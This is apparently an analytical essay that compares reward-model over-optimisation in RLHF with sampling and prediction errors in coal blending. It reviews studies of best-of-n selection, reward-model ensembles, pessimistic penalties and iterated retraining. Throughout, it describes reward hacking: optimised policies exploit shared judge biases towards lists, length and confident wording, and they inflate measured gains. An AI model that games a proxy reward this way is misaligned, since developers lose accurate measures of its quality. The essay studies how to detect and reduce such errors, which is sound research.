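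In this model, going twice as far from the data doubles the shortfall, whereas doubling the number of sampled coal piles from ten to twenty raises it only from 1.54 to 1.87 standard errors. The difference arises because a linear model's errors grow with distance from its data, and the program can choose that distance. The precision of a coal reading depends on the crew's sampling and the laboratory's analysis, and the buyer's choice cannot change it.

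A reward model also scores every response with a single set of parameters. If it scores confident wording slightly too highly, it overrates every confidently worded response, much as the proxy in Gao and colleagues' example overrates long answers. Drawing more responses then adds more candidates that are overrated for the same reason. Averaging several reward models trained on the same comparisons would not remove any error they share.

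Developers usually collect comparisons of responses from the policy before they optimise it, so the data predictably include few responses like those the optimised policy produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the responses it was trained on and on those of the optimised policy. The two sets of responses become less alike as reinforcement learning proceeds.

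### Coverage and best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, but it too can concentrate on responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how much harm this can do. They measure a reward model's accuracy by its root-mean-square error ε on the starting policy's responses, which is the kind of accuracy an ordinary test estimates.

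They also define coverage, which describes how likely the starting policy is to produce the responses a better policy would give. They divide each response's probability under the better policy by its probability under the starting policy, then average this ratio over the better policy's responses. A high average, C, means poor coverage. If the starting policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the better policy gives only those correct answers in the same proportions, C is 20.

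For rewards between 0 and 1, and once n is large enough to make good responses likely to appear, the true reward that best-of-n loses compared with the better policy is at most of the order of:

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable as it was. The average squared error on the selected responses can therefore reach n times ε², so the typical error can reach √n times ε. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate.

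Suppose a reward model that scores responses from 0 to 1 gives one worthless response in 10,000 a perfect score and scores all the others correctly, none of them perfect. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, and a test on 1,000 responses would miss the fault 90% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses will be worthless 63% of the time, so its true value will fall short of its score by an average of 0.63, or 63 times the root-mean-square error. If the 10,000 errors were instead independent and normal with the same root-mean-square error, the average shortfall would be at most about 3.9 times that error.

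The theorem describes the worst case for a given average error, and most reward models do better. Huang and colleagues tested four reward models on school mathematics problems, selecting from up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of responses grew. When the language model was Phi-3-Mini, accuracy ended 5.6% below that of a response picked at random, while the other three reward models raised accuracy by 4% to 13%. Independent errors could not have reduced accuracy below that of a random pick.

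### Accuracy on optimised responses

Few experiments measure a reward model's accuracy directly as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does so in a toy problem where each "response" is a point on a plane. The reward model, a tiny neural network, accurately ranked pairs of points from the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then fell.

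Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to a change in the data combined with a misspecified model, which is also why the straight line fails. The simple model that best fits people's preferences among the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit for later responses, so the error can persist even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy. The toy problem demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how fast accuracy falls in a language model.

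Results from mathematics training are more encouraging. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a judge about 15 times larger that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They checked these estimates against the answer key on 25,600 responses the policy wrote during training. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 7 percentage points, and this gap showed no sign of widening steadily, as it would under over-optimisation. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly the same gain as from training on the answer key itself.

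The judge was less reliable on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave answers to these problems an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. We should expect some overestimation from any imperfect judge on problems selected for their low success rate. The training was also short, at 100 steps, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge. Their results show that over-optimisation need not appear early when the judge is strong and the policy is small, but they don't show whether it would appear later.

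Accuracy on ordinary responses remains a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, training a judge on the gold model's labels raised the policy's peak rating. But with judges that reasoned before answering, the policy's rating later fell below that of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge, at 501 against 542 at the same training step. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the results of training less well than their accuracy on the prompts used in that training.

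### Measured ash and predicted coke strength

Some choices in AI are more like coal sampling than reward modelling. Hu and Tang scored rewritten instructions on a random set of test questions. Each score was an unbiased measurement of that rewrite, so fresh questions removed the average bias. A developer who runs a program's tests or checks an answer against a key is also measuring, although the tests may cover only part of what users want.

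Steelmakers bake blended coal into coke, which has to be strong enough to support the material above it in a blast furnace. Coke strength, unlike ash content, is not a weighted average of the values for the individual coals, because the coals soften and fuse together in the oven. Blenders therefore often use regression or machine learning to predict strength from records of earlier batches.

The steel plant that Nimbalkar and colleagues studied is a recent example of choosing blends by predicted coke quality. Ten coals can be combined in 92,378 ways even if their shares change only in steps of 10%. With records of only 61 batches, a flexible model needs strong regularisation, and a simple one is likely to be misspecified. Either kind of model can overrate a whole group of similar blends, and a genetic algorithm will tend to choose blends from that group.

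The uncertainty can grow quickly. Suppose that in 61 batches the share of one coal averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and that strength varied around a straight line with a standard deviation of one point. If the line is correct, its estimate of average strength has a standard error of 0.13 points at a share of 30%, 0.29 at 40% and 0.78 at 60%. If strength levels off or falls above 45%, the records would contain almost no evidence of it, and the error at 60% could be far larger than 0.78.

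The same blending program can therefore face both kinds of error. Its ash limit uses readings from sampled piles, and a second sample of the chosen piles can check those readings independently. Its strength limit may use a learned model, and refitting that model to a different half of the plant's records could repeat the model's mistake. To check the strength, the plant has to bake a trial batch of the recommended blend and test the coke.

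## Averaging, re-measuring and retraining

A coal buyer can correct an ash reading that is low by chance by sampling the chosen pile again or adjusting the reading towards the average. Developers have tried to correct reward models in similar ways, by combining several models, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, judging the chosen response again, or collecting new labels and retraining. How well each correction works depends largely on how far the models or repeated measurements share the same errors.

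### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose a developer averages k scores of the same response. If each score has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in the mean is:

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first remains. The k scores are therefore equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging also cuts their random noise, which differs from one judgment to the next, to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel's verdicts are therefore much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased.

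Coal sampling has the same limit. ISO's suggested figures give a sample of 17 increments of unwashed coal a variance of 0.29 from sampling and 0.20 from preparation and testing. If a laboratory prepares and tests that one sample four times, all four results share the sampling error. Their correlation is 0.6, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent results, rather than the four that separate samples would give.

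The table applies the formula to a choice among 100 responses. True quality and each reward model's error have a standard deviation of 1, and all errors are normally distributed and independent of quality.

| Reward models averaged | Correlation of their errors | True quality of the chosen response | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
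| 5 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.64 |

### Ensembles of reward models

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a version of OpenAI's 2022 experiment. They trained five proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers deliberately reversed 25% of the labels.

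They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with exact labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, gold reward still eventually fell under the mean, but not under the other two rules. The minimum helps only if at least one model doesn't score the response too highly, so the five models must have disagreed about many of the responses whose mean score was too high.

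Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced the decline in gold reward, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

Coste and colleagues built all five proxies from one language model pretrained on a large body of general text. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues asked whether this made the proxies' errors too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and then trained each five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons.

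The reward models differed more when they had to select summaries. When the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, chose the best of 64 summaries, a single model's choice beat an unselected summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90.0% for five with different pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same errors as the models being tested. A separate language model that had not seen those data also preferred the ensembles, but it detected more decline during reinforcement learning.

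Ensembles did not always prevent that decline. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the weight on the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 in tests with their smallest reward models. The judge's average score for the resulting summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of five differently pretrained ones.

Some faults appeared in every member of an ensemble. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in one set of preference data. In another task the summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give usefully different scores to responses near the borderline between good and bad, but extrapolate in the same way to responses far from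 their training data.

### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

If five judges all overrate confident answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were that much better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error shared by all the judges cannot be measured from their scores alone. Disagreement between judges measures only the part of the error that averaging removes, so penalizing disagreement does not correct the shared part.

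Measuring the error that judges share requires an accurate outside reference, because random noise in the reference looks like an error common to every judge. When Afrin and Shihab used another learned model as the reference for four judges, the judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, but some of that apparent overlap may have come from the reference. Two references with independent errors would solve the problem, much as duplicate samples reveal the error in an ash reading. In practice, two learned references ranked answers to open-ended prompts in somewhat opposite orders (correlation −0.21). On mathematics problems, where an answer key can serve as one reference, 80 pairs of answers were too few to put a useful limit on the shared error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

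Their direct test of ensembles used 120 school mathematics problems with 32 answers each. Panels of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also overstated the chosen answer's quality by less. None of five alternatives to the plain mean, including the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty, clearly picked better answers. The model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, which left little room for any rule to do better than the others.

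*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the proxies are unbiased, the gold reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches the best attainable value at a rate of one over the square root of the number of proxies. If the proxies share a bias, adding more of them moves the policy closer to the optimum for the biased score.

### Pessimistic scores

Taking the minimum of several scores is a form of pessimism, which means lowering a response's score when its true quality is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution over rewards, from which a developer can derive the adjusted score.

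Pessimism resembles shrinkage but can lead to a different choice. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Response A scores 3 with a standard error of 1.5, and response B scores 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Shrinkage reduces A to 0.92 and B to 1.20, so B wins. A pessimistic penalty of one standard error leaves A ahead, at 1.5 against 1.0, while a penalty of two puts B ahead, at 0.5 against 0. The developer has to tune the size of this penalty, whereas the prior determines how much shrinkage to apply.

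Either method needs a standard error for each response. Yu and colleagues instead use a measure of how unfamiliar the response is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses, then penalise each response in proportion to the network's error on it. This doesn't rely on disagreement among the members of an ensemble, so it could in principle catch a response that they all overrate.

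They trained the network only on school mathematics, but the penalty also helped on other tasks. With 512 responses to choose from, it raised accuracy from 8.5% to 10.1% on harder mathematics and from 1.7% to 11.0% on difficult reasoning. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response gave higher accuracy still, 11.9% and 22.1%, so using the reward score made these choices worse. Even with the penalty, accuracy on the reasoning tasks peaked at 18.5% before falling to 11.0% with 512 responses.

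A developer can also hedge by picking a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. Khalaf and colleagues propose tuning the strength of selection to what they call the hacking threshold, beyond which stronger selection does not increase true reward. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested weighted random selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best on both performance measures for every type of error.

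In the simple coal model, the option with the best reading also has the best expected value, so hedging always does harm. When hedging helps, at least one of that model's assumptions must be wrong.

### Judging the winner again

A second reading of the winner is unbiased if its error is independent of the first reading's error. Most reward models always give the same response the same score, so scoring the winner again with the same model adds no information. Some judges write out their reasoning first and give slightly different scores on each run. Averaging those scores removes the variation between runs but not the judge's consistent errors.

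A different model gives a partly independent reading. If the two models' errors are normal, have equal variance and correlation ρ, and don't depend on true quality, the second model overestimates the winner by ρ times as much as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues published scores that show how much a second opinion can miss. Their largest models gave summaries an average score of 0.67 before any selection. After a model had chosen the best of 64, the average scores were:

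| Who scored the chosen summary | Score | Below the choosing model's score |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 | – |
| Models with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 0.25 |
| Models with different pretraining | 2.35 | 0.53 |

Checking with models that had the same pretraining showed less than half the shortfall that checking with differently pretrained models did. On the assumptions above, the errors of models with the same pretraining must have a correlation of at least 0.53, unless the errors of differently pretrained models are negatively correlated. If the differently pretrained models also share errors, as their common bias toward lists and long summaries suggests, the true shortfall is larger than 0.53 points.

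Fresh human judgments don't depend on the reward model's parameters, so they can expose errors that all the models share, but not the labellers' own mistaken preferences. If people favour answers that merely look thorough, a new group of similar people will probably confirm the reward model's mistake.

### Self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang studied self-improvement loops in which a language model replaces its current instructions whenever its best new rewrite outscores them. A second reading works almost as well in these loops as it does for coal.

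Their formula for how much the best of K rewrites overstates its gain is the stockpile formula with one addition:

overstatement = (1 − λ)·s·m_K + c

The symbols s, λ and m_K mean the same as for stockpiles, except that the measured gains of one batch of rewrites replace the ash readings. The new term, c, is the average error shared by the whole batch because every rewrite is compared with the same current instructions. It is zero on fresh questions. On reused questions, the current instructions may have been selected partly because of luck on those same questions, which would make every rewrite look worse than it is. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in but did not isolate it.

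Suppose a model proposes four rewrites whose true effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 16 test questions, the error that differs between rewrites might have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and the test would overstate the winner's gain by 5.1 points. With 256 questions, the error's standard deviation falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

The acceptance rule adds to the bias, because the loop discards any rewrite that doesn't appear to be an improvement. If the loop considers a single rewrite that is actually worse by one standard error, and accepts it, it has overrated that rewrite by 1.5 standard errors on average. Hu and Tang allowed for this when they predicted how much the scores of rewrites accepted in the first round would be overstated. With 16 questions, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the measured overstatement 9.1. With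 64 questions the averages were 3.8 and 3.2, and with 256 they were 1.3 and 0.1. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

The bias builds up when a loop keeps reusing its questions. In experiments with hypotheses fixed in advance, Hu and Tang found that the final score on 16 reused questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely known program for improving instructions automatically. When started from instructions that were already good and given 16 questions for selection, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on each of two classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

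Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth as much testing as the loop itself.

Re-measuring did less to improve the choice of instructions. In one small trial, drawing new questions for every round did not raise the final accuracy. Holding back half of the questions to confirm each winner left accuracy 1.6 points lower than accepting the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. Using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the real gain on one classification task from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model, but made no clear difference on school mathematics. Similarly, a second sample gives a coal buyer a fair reading of the chosen pile but doesn't show which of the others would have been better.

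### New labels and retraining

Developers can also ask people to compare responses from the optimised policy, train a new reward model on those labels and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. In one long run, a policy that moves a distance d gains d(α − β·log d) in gold reward. If the developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds, each covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)). Adding the rounds together gives:

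gold reward = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k and leaves the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues believe that β mainly reflects unfamiliar responses and α mainly reflects selection on noise. If so, retraining repairs the damage from unfamiliar responses, but selection on noise causes the same loss in every round because each new proxy is as noisy as the last.

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, for example, a single run reaches its highest gold reward of 1.48 at a distance of 7.4. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach 3.53.

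The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but either assumption may not hold. A developer who pools the labels from all rounds gives each new proxy more data, which could also reduce its noise. The formula also can't hold for large k, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because it predicts that more rounds always help. Each round repeats the beginning of the curve, where their formula is much too steep.

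*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at those divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. But improvements became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

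The best results came from pooling all the labels and restarting the policy from its original state in each round. Continuing with the policy from the previous round, as Gao and colleagues' estimate assumes, worked badly. A policy that had over-optimised in the early rounds rarely recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The experiment supports the prediction that retraining helps, but not the predicted rate of log k.

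*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a move towards updating the reward model and the policy together. Its own method improves the reward model at every training step using new responses from the policy. This training is self-supervised, so it doesn't rely on new human labels. It could keep the reward model up to date with the policy's responses, but it provides no outside evidence about errors already in the reward model's scores.

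### Tracing the source of an error

Because each repair removes some errors and leaves others, a developer can use the results to work out where an error comes from.

| Source of the error | Averaging repeated scores from one judge | Averaging several models | Fresh human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between a judge's runs | Reduces it | Reduces it | Avoids it |
| One model's random seed | No effect | Reduces it | Avoids it |
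| Training data that the models share | No effect | Little effect | Usually exposes it |
| Tastes that the labellers share | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The random error in an ash reading is the kind in the first row, as long as the crew takes a new sample each time. In the reward-model experiments, ensembles helped but left faults that all their members shared, so those experiments contain errors from at least the second and third rows.

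Retraining can show whether unfamiliar responses are part of the problem only if the amount of data stays the same. Pooling labels over four rounds gives the last proxy four times as much data as the first, and more data would help even without new kinds of response. Wolf and colleagues also trained proxies on only the latest round's labels. These proxies had no more data than the first, yet they too prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. The fresh labels must have helped because they covered responses like those the optimised policy was producing. Pooling worked even better, so too little data was also part of the problem.
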